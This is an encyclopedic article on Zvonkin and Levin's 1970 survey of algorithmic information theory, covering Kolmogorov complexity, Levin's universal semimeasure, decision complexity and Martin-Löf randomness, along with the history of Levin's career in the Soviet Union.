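# Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey: the universal semimeasure and algorithmic randomness

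## The 1970 survey and the complexity of a finite object

*The Complexity of Finite Objects…* is a 1970 survey of algorithmic information theory by Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin, two students of the Moscow mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The theory measures the information in a single object, such as a string of zeros and ones, by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Zvonkin and Levin gathered the results that Kolmogorov's circle had reached since about 1964, supplied proofs, and added new theorems. The best known of these, due to Levin, is that there exists a universal semimeasure, an assignment of weights to strings that dominates, up to a constant factor, every distribution a randomized algorithm can produce.

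*Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk* received the manuscript on 7 August 1970 and published it the same year. S. M. Rudolfer's English translation appeared in *Russian Mathematical Surveys*. The Russian title, as Math-Net.Ru lists it, has *обоснование* ("foundation" or "justification") where the English has "development". The Russian word describes the contents better, because Zvonkin and Levin wanted to base the notions of information and randomness on the theory of algorithms.

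Kolmogorov suggested the article. He also reviewed it carefully and proposed many corrections, according to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* by Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen. The article's five parts cover the complexity of a finite object; algorithmic problems and "complexity of solution" (decision complexity, the length of the shortest program that gives any digit of a word on request); random processes that an algorithm can carry out; random sequences; and the quantity of information.

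Most theorems in the survey have a name in brackets, which helps a reader tell earlier results from new ones. The survey credits Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff with the theorem that makes complexity well defined. It credits Donald Loveland with the basic facts about decision complexity, Janis Barzdin with several results on sets that an algorithm can list, and Per Martin-Löf with a theorem on how complexity must dip along any infinite sequence. Kolodii, Levin, Loveland and Mishin share credit for one theorem. Most of the new material is under Levin's name alone.

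### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin

Solomonoff had the idea first, while working on inductive inference. He wanted to base predictions on the simplest programs that fit the data, and issued technical reports in 1960 and 1962 and two journal articles in 1964. Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same notion of complexity in 1963–64. In *Три подхода к определению понятия «количество информации»* ("Three approaches to the definition of the concept 'quantity of information'"; Kolmogorov 1965), he described the combinatorial approach, in which a variable with N possible values has entropy log₂ N, and the probabilistic approach, then introduced the algorithmic approach. Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York, arrived at a similar definition in 1965.

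Kolmogorov acknowledged Solomonoff's priority in print once he learned of it. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) write that almost nobody had noticed Solomonoff's work until then. They credit Kolmogorov's clear definitions and proofs, as well as his fame, for the greater attention his work received. Solomonoff had presented his argument for the central theorem as an outline of heuristic reasoning. Kolmogorov told Levin to read and cite Solomonoff, and Levin soon gave up in frustration. But later, in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Levin called Solomonoff's approach very important conceptually. He attributed its technical problems to the use of ordinary probability measures, which fit badly with algorithms that may never finish.

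Levin did his share of the survey as an undergraduate. He was born on 2 November 1948, according to the University of Waterloo's *Leonid Levin* page, so he was 21 when the manuscript was submitted. As a schoolboy in Kiev, he had tried to measure the length of the shortest arithmetic predicate provable of just one number, but got stuck because the answer depended on how arithmetic was formalized. A teacher at Kolmogorov's boarding school in Moscow passed the question on to Kolmogorov, who replied that he had answered it in a forthcoming article.

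At Moscow State University, Levin became an elected leader in the Communist youth league and did not follow his party supervisors' instructions. When he finished his studies in 1970, his letter of recommendation mentioned this misbehaviour, and the graduate school did not admit him. V'yugin (2019), in *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*, blames a veto by the KGB and the party committee, and adds that Levin's Jewish origin counted against him. Kolmogorov found him a job in the statistical laboratory with the help of the university's rector.

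Levin wrote a thesis anyway, dated January 1971. He could not defend it in Moscow, so the defence took place in Novosibirsk. Bienvenu and colleagues date the defence to 1971, but Shanin's *Referee's report on Leonid Levin's dissertation* (2010) has the date 27 November 1972, so the vote may have come later than is usually said. All the reviews were positive, but the jury rejected the thesis and referred in its report to Levin's "unclear political position", which in effect barred him from defending any thesis in the Soviet Union.

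This is why Levin often published his discoveries years after making them. In *1971 dissertation of Leonid A. Levin*, he explains that he had to leave out many results because Soviet rules required a dissertation to rest on published work. Some of these results survive in letters he wrote to Kolmogorov in the autumn and winter of 1970–71. One letter contains a criterion of randomness that he later published in Levin (1973), *The concept of a random sequence*. The dissertation, which circulated in a few copies, opens with a uniform treatment of the many measures of complexity then in use. This treatment did not appear in a journal until Levin (1976), *Various measures of complexity for finite objects (axiomatic description)*. Fearing that the journals would soon close to him too, Levin rushed out very short papers between 1973 and 1977, with many claims and no proofs, and other mathematicians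 understood many of the ideas only much later. He emigrated to the United States in 1978.

### Words, algorithms and programs

A *word* is a finite string of zeros and ones. Zvonkin and Levin number the words by length, and alphabetically within each length, so the empty word has number 0, the word 0 has number 1, the word 1 has number 2, and the word 00 has number 3. They then use "word" and "number" interchangeably. The length l(x) of the word with number x is therefore about log₂ x, and several of the proofs below depend on this.

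They also need to pack two words into one without a comma between them. To do this, they double every digit of the first word, write 01 as an end mark, and then write the second word. The pair (10, 111) becomes 110001111. A machine reads the digits two at a time until it meets an unequal pair, and the second word begins right after that pair. The first word and its end mark together take up twice the word's length plus two digits.

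A *partial recursive function* is a function that some algorithm computes. The algorithm may run forever on some inputs, and the function is undefined there. If the algorithm halts on every input, the function is *general recursive*. Zvonkin and Levin accept Church's hypothesis, which says that the formal definition captures every algorithm. The algorithms can be numbered, so there is a universal function U(n, p), which applies algorithm number n to the input p.

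Now let F be any partial recursive function, and think of it as a decoder. The complexity of a word x with respect to F is the length of the shortest program from which F recovers x:

K_F(x) = min { l(p) : F(p) = x },

and it is infinite if no program works. So far this depends entirely on F. A decoder with the text of *Hamlet* built into it can give *Hamlet* a complexity of one digit.

### The optimality theorem

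Kolmogorov and Solomonoff's theorem removes most of that dependence. There is a decoder F₀, called optimal, such that for every other decoder G some constant C satisfies

K_F₀(x) ≤ K_G(x) + C for all words x.

The proof puts a machine's number in front of its program. Write n̄ for the word n with its digits doubled and the end mark added, and let F₀ turn the input n̄p into U(n, p). Take any decoder G, with number g, and let p be its shortest program for x. Then F₀, given the word ḡp, runs algorithm g on p and outputs x. The length of ḡp is l(p) + 2l(g) + 2. The constant is 2l(g) + 2, which depends on G but not on x.

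The *plain complexity* K(x) is the complexity of x with respect to a fixed optimal decoder. The same argument yields a conditional version, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a machine that is also given y.

Any two optimal decoders give values of K that differ by at most a constant, however long the word. The choice of optimal decoder therefore doesn't affect how fast complexity grows. For example, if the first n digits of a sequence have complexity about n/2 under one optimal decoder, they have complexity about n/2 under all of them.

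The complexity of a single word depends on which optimal decoder we choose. For any word w, we can define a decoder that outputs w on the empty program and treats every program of the form 1p as F₀ treats p. This decoder is also optimal, since it adds at most one digit to any word's complexity, but it gives K(w) = 0. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that the number K(x) has no meaning for a particular string, and they think this has put people off the subject. It seems to have bothered Levin, whom V'yugin remembers dreaming in the later 1970s of a universal language concise enough to make the hidden constants reasonable.

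### Most words are incompressible

A decoder that copies its input shows that K(x) ≤ l(x) + C. A counting argument shows that this bound is nearly the best possible for most words. There are 2ⁿ words of length n, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n, and each program yields at most one word. So at least one word of every length n has complexity n or more. Similarly, fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ words have a program shorter than n − m, which is less than a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of the words of length n. For example, taking m = 10, fewer than one word in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

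When a fair coin is tossed a million times, a word of a million zeros has the same probability as any other particular record of the tosses, 2 to the power −1,000,000. Their complexities usually differ greatly. An algorithm that prints a given number of zeros can produce the first word from the number 1,000,000, which is a word of 19 digits in the survey's numbering, so the complexity of the zeros is at most 19 plus a constant. The record of the tosses has complexity at least 999,980 with probability above 1 − 2⁻²⁰, so the chance of a shorter program is less than one in a million. This difference in complexity gives some support to the feeling that a million zeros would be suspicious, which the equal probabilities do not explain.

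### No algorithm computes K

No algorithm computes K. If one did, a second algorithm could take a number m, go through the words in order, and stop at the first word x with K(x) > m. It would always find one, because only finitely many words have programs of length m or less. But then m, written as a word of about log₂ m digits, would serve as a program for x. So K(x) would be at most log₂ m + C for some constant C, but also greater than m, which is impossible for large m. The argument is related to Berry's paradox about "the smallest number not nameable in under eleven words", which Chaitin later used as the basis for a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

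The survey includes a stronger theorem of Kolmogorov's, that no algorithm can give K(x) correctly for an infinite set of words, even if it gives no answer for the rest. The proof runs the search inside a suitable part of that set. Lower bounds are no easier to find. The largest nondecreasing function that stays below K tends to infinity, but more slowly than any computable function that does so. An algorithm can list all the words that have a program shorter than themselves, but by a theorem of Barzdin's, none can list an infinite set of words that have no such program. Any algorithm can therefore certify only finitely many of these words, even though the great majority of words at every length have no program more than a few digits shorter than themselves.

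K(x) can, however, be approximated from above. Given x, we can run all programs shorter than l(x) + C for t steps each and take as our estimate the length of the shortest one that has produced x, or l(x) + C if none has. As t grows, the estimate never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x) because the shortest program for x halts after finitely many steps. But we cannot generally tell when it has reached K(x), because a shorter program may still be running, and we have no general way to distinguish a program that will halt later from one that will run forever. The universal semimeasure can also be approximated from only one side, but from below.

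In practice one has to use computable upper bounds on K, such as the code lengths of a compression program. Levin found that a partial recursive function Φ bounds K from above, up to a constant, if and only if the number of words with Φ(x) = a is at most a constant times 2ᵃ. The earlier counting argument shows that this condition is necessary. To show that it is sufficient, one lists the words with Φ(x) = a and encodes each by its place in the list, padded so that the length of the code determines a.

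Computable upper bounds on complexity can be very poor, as Barzdin and Petri proved. If an algorithm can list a set of numbers, the set can be written as a sequence with a 1 at each place that belongs to the set and a 0 everywhere else. The first n digits can be recovered from n and the number up to n that the algorithm lists last, because once that number appears, no other number up to n will be added. Describing these two numbers takes a small multiple of log n bits. Barzdin and Petri built such a set for which every upper bound computable on all words is at least n/C, where C depends on the bound. A compressor that always halts therefore cannot shrink the first n digits below some fixed fraction of their length, even though their true complexity is logarithmic.

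### A warning about the letter K

The survey's K is plain complexity, which many later authors write as C(x). They reserve K(x) for *prefix complexity*, which allows only programs that mark their own end. Levin and his colleague Peter Gács published that notion in 1974, though one form of it already appears in Levin's dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010). He proves there that it lies between the survey's K(x) and K(x) + 2 log₂ K(x), up to a constant. For a million coin tosses, the two complexities can therefore differ by about 40 binary digits, plus the constant. The difference is negligible for most purposes, but because of it the theory's simplest inequality, K(x) ≤ l(x) + C, holds for plain complexity and not for prefix complexity.

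## The universal semimeasure

In the third part of the survey, Zvonkin and Levin move from program lengths to probabilities. They take a machine whose input comes from tosses of a fair coin and study the probability that its output begins with a given word.

### Processes fed with coin tosses

Their machines are *processes*. A process reads a sequence of zeros and ones, writes another, and never retracts a digit it has written. Formally, it is a partial recursive function F from words to words such that if F(x) exists and y is a beginning of x, then F(y) also exists and is a beginning of F(x). To apply F to an infinite sequence, we run it on longer and longer beginnings of the sequence. The outputs extend one another, so they form a single sequence, which may be finite or infinite. Later authors call such a machine monotone.

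The first half of Theorem 3.1, due to Levin, is that if a process reading coin tosses writes an infinite sequence with probability 1, its output has a computable measure. This means an algorithm can compute the probability that the output begins with any given word y, to any accuracy. To get within ε of this probability, we look for a number m such that, with probability above 1 − ε, the process has written more than l(y) digits after m tosses. Such an m exists because the output is almost surely infinite. We then add up the probabilities of the words of length m that make the process write something beginning with y. The only inputs we can misjudge are those on which the process has not yet written enough digits, and their total probability is below ε.

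The second half of the theorem says that every computable measure Q arises in this way from fair coin tosses. Read a binary sequence as a number between 0 and 1, and let g be the distribution function of Q. If α is a uniformly random number, then g⁻¹(α) has the distribution Q. The process reads the digits of α one by one and writes whatever beginning all the still-possible outputs share. Suppose the first output digit should be 1 with probability 1/3. The process tosses the coin until the results determine whether α lies below or above 2/3, then writes 0 or 1 accordingly. After n tosses, only one of the 2ⁿ possible results leaves this undecided, so the process needs two tosses on average. It can get stuck only on a countable set of inputs, which has probability zero.

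### When the output may stop

A process may also stop producing output. For instance, it could read some digits as the description of a search and write nothing more until the search succeeds. If there is nothing to find, it never writes another digit.

Take a process that reads two tosses. After 00 it writes a single 0 and then nothing. After 01 it writes zeros for ever, after 10 a zero followed by ones for ever, and after 11 ones for ever. Let q(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. Then q(0) = 3/4, but q(00) and q(01) are only 1/4 each. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the output stops at 0. In general,

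q(x) ≥ q(x0) + q(x1),

and an assignment of nonnegative weights with this property, and with a weight of at most 1 for the empty word, is a *semimeasure*. The survey has the phrase "semi-computable measure" instead, because the weights do form an ordinary probability measure if finite outputs count as outcomes alongside infinite ones. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, argues that this is the better way to see them.

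By Theorem 3.2, the semimeasures that processes can produce are exactly the lower semicomputable ones, those whose values an algorithm can approximate ever more closely from below. It is simple to show that every semimeasure produced by a process is lower semicomputable. We run the process for t steps on all words of length up to t and add up the weights of the inputs that have already led to x. The sum never decreases as t grows, and it tends to q(x). As with the estimates of K(x), we cannot generally tell how close the sum is to q(x).

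For the converse, we build a process from the estimates. As the estimate for x grows, we assign to x more and more of the interval from 0 to 1, always inside the part that belongs to the word one digit shorter. The process reads its input as a point in the interval and writes the longest word whose part contains that point. The estimates for x0 and x1 may for a time add up to more than the estimate for x. The survey scales them down in proportion, which could take back a part of the interval that the process has already used. Levin avoids this problem in his dissertation by delaying their growth instead. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, describes Levin's proof as an outline and gives a detailed construction, adapted from one by the mathematician Adam Day.

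### A semimeasure that dominates all the others

The processes can be numbered, and there is a universal process H(i, x) that simulates process i on input x. Theorem 3.3 uses it much as the optimality theorem for complexity uses a universal function. A machine reads coin tosses until it has a complete self-delimiting code for some number i, in which each digit is doubled and 01 marks the end. It then runs process i on the tosses that follow. R is the semimeasure of the machine's output.

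Now let Q be the output semimeasure of process i. The tosses begin with the code of i with probability 2 to the power −l(ī), where ī is that code. Once they have done so, the machine writes x with probability Q(x). Therefore

R(x) ≥ Q(x)/C for all words x, with C = 2 to the power l(ī).

For process number 5, the word is 10 and its code is 110001, which has six digits, so C = 2⁶ = 64. If process 5 writes some word with probability p, the universal machine writes it with probability at least p/64, however long the word is. The constant grows roughly as the square of the process's number, and for process number 1,000,000 it is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

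The choice of numbering affects R, but any two universal semimeasures dominate each other and so agree up to a constant factor. Another way to construct one is to list all lower semicomputable semimeasures Q₁, Q₂, … and take a weighted sum of them, with positive weights that add up to at most 1. The sum dominates each Qᵢ with a constant equal to the inverse of its weight. Sterkenburg notes that universal machines and such mixtures, with lower semicomputable weights, yield the same class of semimeasures. He also proves that any computable measure that gives no single sequence a positive probability can replace the fair coin without changing the class. Later authors usually write M for R, and many call it algorithmic probability, as in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021).

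### Why no computable measure is universal

Zvonkin and Levin remark, without proof, that no computable measure dominates all the other computable measures, and give this as one reason for admitting semi-computable ones. One can prove the remark with a diagonal argument like the one the philosopher Hilary Putnam used against computable methods of induction.

Suppose P is a computable measure that dominates all the others. It dominates the uniform measure, so every word has positive weight. We build a sequence digit by digit. When we have a word x, the weights P(x0) and P(x1) add up to P(x), so at least one is at most half of P(x). We compute both more and more accurately until we are sure one is below two thirds of P(x), and choose that digit. The first n digits of the resulting sequence have weight at most (2/3)ⁿ.

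But the sequence is computable, so some computable measure gives it probability 1. If P dominated that measure with a constant C, then (2/3)ⁿ would have to stay above 1/C for every n. This fails at the eleventh digit for C = 64, and at some digit for any other C.

We cannot carry out this construction against R. To choose a digit that R does not favour, we need an upper bound on the weight of x0 or x1, but we have only lower bounds, so a digit that looks unlikely now may gain weight later. Some sequences consist entirely of digits that R does not favour, but none of them is computable, because R dominates the measure concentrated on any given computable sequence and so gives every initial segment of that sequence a weight above some fixed positive number.

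R must also be missing some weight. Suppose R gave the empty word weight 1 and lost nothing at any word. The weights of all words of length n would then add up to 1, and we could improve the estimates from below until their sum exceeded 1 − ε. Each estimate would be within ε of the true value, so R would be a computable measure, which is impossible.

### "A priori probability"

Statisticians often want to know which distribution could have produced a given sequence at random. Zvonkin and Levin argue that if we know nothing about the sequence beforehand, the weakest assertion we can make is that it could have come from R, since R is larger than every other candidate up to a constant factor. In this sense R corresponds to the intuitive idea of "a priori probability". They add that it is hard to base statistics on R because R is not computable.

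Zvonkin and Levin's example is a run of n zeros followed by a 1. The English translation of the survey has "non-occurrence" of a 1 after the zeros, but in the dissertation a 1 does occur, as the mathematics requires. The probability R(0ⁿ1) is at least 1/(Cn log² n) for some constant C, because a process can read a short self-delimiting code for n, about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n digits long, and then write n zeros and a 1.

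In the other direction, no two of the words 1, 01, 001, … can begin the same output, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore, at most a fraction 1/C of the numbers n up to N can have R(0ⁿ1) above C/n. This bound is slightly stronger than the survey's, which has an extra factor of log² n. So R(0ⁿ1) is typically 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

For special values of n, the weight R gives to n zeros followed by a 1 is much larger than 1/n. A process can read a code for m and write 2ᵐ zeros and a 1. For m = 20 the code has ten digits, so the process writes 1,048,576 zeros and a 1 with probability at least 1/1024. R gives this string at least that probability divided by a constant that depends on the process but not on m. As m grows, this bound shrinks only as 1/m², while 1/n shrinks as 2⁻ᵐ. Under R, a long run of zeros is therefore more likely to end at a length that has a short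 description.

The survey warns in a footnote against a hasty application. If we know that the sun has risen for 10,000 years, we can conclude that the probability of it not rising tomorrow is about 1 in 3,650,000 only if we know nothing else about the sun.

### Decision complexity and R

Many words are pieces of something longer, cut off at an arbitrary place. The survey's examples include the approximate value of a physical constant, a table of random numbers and a newspaper cutting. Plain complexity K(x) includes the information needed to specify the cut, which has little to do with the source. Donald Loveland's *decision complexity* KR(x) leaves this out. It is the length of the shortest program p such that a fixed optimal machine, given p and i, outputs the i-th digit of x for every i up to l(x). The machine may do anything for larger i. For a word of n zeros, K is about log₂ n for most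 n, but KR stays below a constant. The decision complexity of an infinite sequence's beginnings stays bounded exactly when the sequence is computable.

Theorem 3.4 connects this quantity with R:

|KR(x) − (−log₂ R(x))| ≤ 2 log₂ KR(x) + C.

A shortest decision program p for x gives an upper bound on −log₂ R(x). A process can read coin tosses as a self-delimiting code for the length of p, followed by p itself, and then write the digits that p yields for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The code and p together take KR(x) + 2 log₂ KR(x) tosses, up to an additive constant, and the process writes x whenever the tosses spell them out. Since R dominates the process's output distribution up to a constant factor, −log₂ R(x) ≤ KR(x) + 2 log₂ KR(x) + O(1).

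For the opposite bound, we turn a large probability into a short program. Let k be −log₂ R(x), rounded down. Given k, an algorithm can list all words with a weight above 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, because the estimates from below eventually pass that value for each of them. These words form a tree that contains x. The number of branches never falls as the tree grows, and it always stays below 2ᵏ⁺¹ because the weights of words on separate branches add up to at most 1.

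Let A be the last fork on the way to x. We can find A from the number of branches the tree has when it first forks there, which takes at most k + 1 digits to write. One more digit specifies which side of the fork to follow. The path has no forks from there to the end of x, so the algorithm can read off each digit of x as the tree reaches it. We must also supply k in self-delimiting form, which takes about 2 log₂ k digits. The whole program has about k + 2 log₂ k digits.

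### What randomized machines can do

The theorem implies that a randomized machine can write a particular infinite sequence with positive probability only if the sequence is computable, a result de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro had proved in 1956. If the probability is positive, R stays above some positive number on all beginnings of the sequence, so their decision complexity is bounded and the sequence is computable. Coin tosses therefore don't help a machine write out, for example, the list of all programs that halt.

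Zvonkin and Levin object to the conclusion that randomized machines can do nothing new, because some tasks have many acceptable solutions. The simplest such task is to write any non-computable sequence. A machine can do this with probability 1 by copying its coin tosses, since only countably many sequences are computable.

Barzdin found that a randomized machine can, with high probability, list an infinite set of words whose complexity is at least half their length, which no deterministic algorithm can do. The machine tosses a coin 20 times, then 22, then 24, and so on, and lists the record of each run. A record of n tosses has a program shorter than n/2 with probability below 2 to the power −n/2. These probabilities add up to less than 1/500, so the chance that the machine ever lists a word of lower complexity is below 1/500.

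Levin also proved that if a randomized machine can solve such a task with any positive probability, another can solve it with probability as close to 1 as we like. Roughly speaking, there must be some opening tosses after which nearly all continuations succeed, and we can build those tosses into the machine. Zvonkin and Levin warn that this construction is not always effective, because we may have no method for finding the tosses.

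A set of numbers is *hyperimmune* if it is infinite and so sparse that no computable function bounds its i-th element for every i. Agafonov and Levin proved that no randomized machine can list an infinite subset of a given hyperimmune set with positive probability. If one could, another could do it with probability above 2/3. We could then simulate this second machine on more and more inputs until at least two thirds of them, by weight, had led to i listed numbers. At least one of these inputs would belong to a successful run, so the largest number listed would be a computable bound on the i-th element of the set, contradicting hyperimmunity. However, Petri showed that a randomized machine can produce *some* hyperimmune set.

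Randomized machines can also produce noncomputable sequences that no algorithm can convert into a random sequence and back. V'yugin (2021), in *Degrees of randomized computability*, constructs many kinds of these sequences, each kind produced with positive probability.

### Prefix complexity and the coding theorem

The example of the zeros can be developed into a simpler theory. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that R(0ⁿ1) is, up to a constant factor, the largest lower semicomputable assignment to the whole numbers of weights m(n) that sum to at most 1. The survey does not pursue this, but Levin introduced the logarithm of m in his dissertation a few months later.

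The corresponding notion for programs is prefix complexity, in which every program must mark its own end. Chaitin published it in 1975, independently of Levin and Gács. Adding extra digits to a working program leaves its output unchanged on Levin's machines but results in no output on Chaitin's, though the resulting complexities agree up to a constant.

By the *coding theorem*, −log₂ m(n) equals the prefix complexity of n up to a constant. A shortest program of length k already gives n a probability of 2⁻ᵏ on a machine fed with coin tosses, so m(n) cannot be much smaller than 2⁻ᵏ. *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity and universal probability* (Vitányi, 2013) proves the other direction by dividing up the interval from 0 to 1. Whenever an estimate of m(n) passes a new power of 1/2, n gets a new piece half as long as that power. The pieces for n have a total length of at most m(n), so there is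 room for all the numbers. The longest piece contains all binary sequences that start with a certain string. This string serves as a program for n and is at most about three bits longer than −log₂ m(n). The shortest program therefore accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the total probability of n, however many longer programs there are.

Vitányi also supplied the first complete written proof of the conditional version, in which the machine is given a word y as extra input. The result depends on how we define conditional probability. If we use the usual definition, dividing a joint probability by the total probability of y, the two sides can differ by an amount of order log n for words y of length n.

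### Monotone complexity and Gács's gap

An equally exact theorem for R would equate −log₂ R(x), up to a constant, with the *monotone complexity* of x. This is the length of the shortest input from which an optimal process writes something that begins with x. Levin defined it in a letter to Kolmogorov written by January 1971, and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently introduced a version in 1972. Monotone complexity is at least −log₂ R(x) minus a constant, because the shortest input alone contributes its share of the probability. Levin conjectured that it is also at most −log₂ R(x) plus a constant.

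Péter Gács refuted the conjecture in 1983 by showing that for infinitely many words the difference exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the word's length. This function tends to infinity, but so slowly that it stays in single digits for any word anyone could write down. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, raised the lower bound to the order of log log n for words of length n. For some words, then, the many longer inputs together contribute far more probability than the shortest one, which the coding theorem rules out for whole numbers. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bounds the difference from above by the monotone complexity of the number −log₂ R(x) plus a constant, which is at most of the order of log n.

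## Random sequences and the quantity of information

In the fourth part of the survey, Zvonkin and Levin argue that the common explanation of probability by frequency is circular. According to this explanation, if we toss a fair coin many times, the share of heads will always come close to 1/2. They object to the word "always" because a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. The share of heads comes close to 1/2 only with a probability close to 1, so the explanation relies on the notion it should explain.

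### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study random sequences, which he called *collectives*, as geometry studies lines and planes. In a collective of zeros and ones, the share of ones must tend to a limit, and the limit must stay the same when we pick out a subsequence by a rule that decides whether to include each digit from the earlier digits alone. The sequence 010101… fails, because one such rule picks out only the ones. Abraham Wald proved in the 1930s that collectives exist for any countable list of selection rules, and Alonzo Church suggested in 1940 that the list should contain exactly the computable rules.

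But collectives can violate other laws of probability. In fair coin tossing, with probability 1, the share of ones swings above and below 1/2 as it converges, and the law of the iterated logarithm gives the size of the swings. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that for any countable list of rules there is a collective in which the ones never outnumber the zeros. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, point out that Wald's construction already yields one. Given n rules, Wald sorts the places of the sequence into 2ⁿ classes, according to which rules select them, and fills each class with 010101…. Every rule selects a union of classes, so the share of ones among the places it selects converges to 1/2. But the ones never outnumber the zeros in any class, so they never do in the whole sequence.

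A gambler could get rich on such a sequence. If the lead of the zeros tends to infinity, she bets a small fixed sum on 0 every time. Otherwise the lead returns infinitely often to some value d and, after a certain point, never falls below it. From then on she stakes everything on 0 whenever the lead is d. She does not need to know d or the point in advance, because she can divide her starting money among all the possibilities. Ville called a gambler's capital, as a function of the digits so far, a *martingale*. The bets are fair, so her capital after a string x is the average of her capitals after x0 and x1.

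Kolmogorov found an even more striking defect. He reported in an October 1967 talk that some collectives in Church's sense, with limit 1/2, have beginnings of length n whose complexity is only of order log n. Bienvenu and colleagues reprint the talk's abstract in translation.

### Martin-Löf tests

The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who studied with Kolmogorov in 1964–65, published a definition in 1966 that avoids these failures. It builds on Kolmogorov's idea that a sequence is non-random if we can find enough regularities in it. A regularity is a property that an algorithm can verify and that few sequences have. A regularity of m bits occurs with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

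Let P be a computable measure. A *P-test* is a computable function F that assigns a whole number to every word and satisfies

P{ω : F(ω) ≥ m} ≤ 2⁻ᵐ for every m > 0,

where F(ω) is the least upper bound of F on the beginnings of the infinite sequence ω. The test rejects ω if F(ω) is infinite. If no P-test rejects ω, then ω is *random* with respect to P.

For example, a test can reject a sequence with random coin tosses in the odd places and zeros in the even places. Let F(x) be the number of even places in x before the first even place that holds a 1. F reaches m only if the first m even places all hold 0, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ under the uniform measure L, so F is an L-test. F grows without bound on the example sequence, so it rejects the sequence as a record of fair tosses.

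If F did not have to be computable, no sequence would be random, because every single sequence has probability zero under L, and for every set of probability zero some function satisfies the inequality and rejects the whole set. But there are only countably many algorithms, so all the computable tests together reject only a set of probability zero. Every random sequence obeys any law of probability whose violations an algorithm can detect, including the law of large numbers and the law of the iterated logarithm. The claim that experiments produce only random sequences remains a physical assumption, as it was for von Mises.

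Martin-Löf also proved that every computable measure P has a *universal test*, which finds at least as many bits of regularity as any other P-test, less a constant (Theorem 4.1). To build it, we list all algorithms and trim each so that it satisfies the inequality. Before a trimmed algorithm raises a value to m, it computes the probability of all the sequences that would then have value m or more, and leaves the value unchanged if this probability might exceed 2⁻ᵐ. The universal test subtracts i + 1 from the value of algorithm number i and takes the largest result. The subtraction shrinks the i-th probability bound by a factor of 2ⁱ⁺¹, so the bounds sum to at most 2⁻ᵐ.

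Martin-Löf used the universal L-test to define a specific random sequence, the first in alphabetical order on which the test never exceeds 1. One could call this exact definition a regularity, but no algorithm can detect it.

### Regularity and complexity

Let p(x) be the number of bits of regularity that the universal L-test finds in the word x. The test may notice a regularity in x only after reading further digits, so p(x) is the smallest value that it gives to words of length n beginning with x, in the limit of large n. Theorem 4.4, again Martin-Löf's, states that length minus regularity is nearly the same as complexity:

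|(l(x) − p(x)) − K(x)| ≤ 4 log₂ l(x) + C.

The upper bound on K(x) comes from counting the words of length n that have at least n − a bits of regularity. There are at most 2ᵃ of them, because each has weight 2⁻ⁿ and their total weight is at most 2ᵃ⁻ⁿ. An algorithm can list them, so n, a and the position of x in the list are enough to recover x. The lower bound holds because a complexity far below the length is itself a regularity. Few words have short programs, and an algorithm that estimates K from above eventually finds each one that does.

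If ω is random with respect to L, its first n digits have complexity at least n − 4 log₂ n − C for every n. A program for the first million digits can therefore be at most about 80 + C digits shorter than the digits themselves. Zvonkin and Levin note that the bound also holds with 2 log₂ n in place of 4 log₂ n.

The converse is false. Replacing the digits in places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of a random sequence with zeros changes at most about log₂ n of the first n digits. The complexity of the first n digits therefore drops by little more than log₂ n and stays above n − 4 log₂ n − C, for some constant C. But the new sequence is not random, because a test that checks only those places rejects it.

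Martin-Löf first considered calling a sequence random if the complexity of its first n digits never falls below n − C, but he discovered that no such sequence exists. Suppose a sequence begins with 101, which is word number 12 in the survey's numbering. We can recover the first 15 digits from the next 12 alone, by counting those 12 and writing word number 12 in front of them. The same method works for the first k digits of any sequence, however large k is. If they form word number m, the first m + k digits have complexity at most m + C, and k is about log₂ of the total length. So every sequence has infinitely many beginnings of length n with complexity at most about n − log₂ n.

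Zvonkin and Levin prove this by a different argument, as Theorem 2.6, and quote a sharper form. Let f be a computable function. If the sum of 2^(−f(n)) over all n diverges, no sequence can keep the complexity of its first n terms above n − f(n), up to a constant, for every n. If the sum converges, almost every sequence does.

These oscillations arise because plain complexity also counts information about the cut. In the example, the program's length carries information about the word. Levin calls such information distortive in *Rarity for Semimeasures*.

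### What processes do to random sequences

The survey also contains two theorems of Levin's about randomness under computation. Let F be a process and Q the distribution of its output when its input has distribution P. By Theorem 4.2, if ω is P-random and F turns it into an infinite sequence, that sequence is Q-random. If a Q-test rejected the output, running F and then applying that test would be a P-test that rejects ω. By the same theorem, a process that writes infinite output with P-probability 1 does so on every P-random sequence.

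The process that writes a 0 after every digit it reads turns a random sequence of coin tosses into the alternating sequence of our example. The alternating sequence is therefore random with respect to another measure, A, under which each pair of digits is 00 or 10, with probability 1/2 each.

By Theorem 4.3, every sequence that is random for some computable measure is either computable or can be turned into an L-random sequence by one process and turned back by another. For the alternating sequence, the first process just deletes the zeros in the even places. In general, Levin uses the distribution function from Theorem 3.1, which translates between fair tosses and any computable measure. The translation can fail at a single sequence with positive probability, but such a sequence is computable. It can also fail on an interval of probability zero, but such an interval contains no random sequences.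 Steven Kautz later reproved the theorem.

So for noncomputable sequences, changing the computable measure yields no essentially new kind of randomness. But some sequences are not random for any computable measure. Zvonkin and Levin's example is the sequence that records which inputs a universal algorithm halts on. The same is true of the noncomputable sequences that V'yugin generated with randomized machines, which no algorithm can convert into random ones and back.

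### Testing a hypothesis against R

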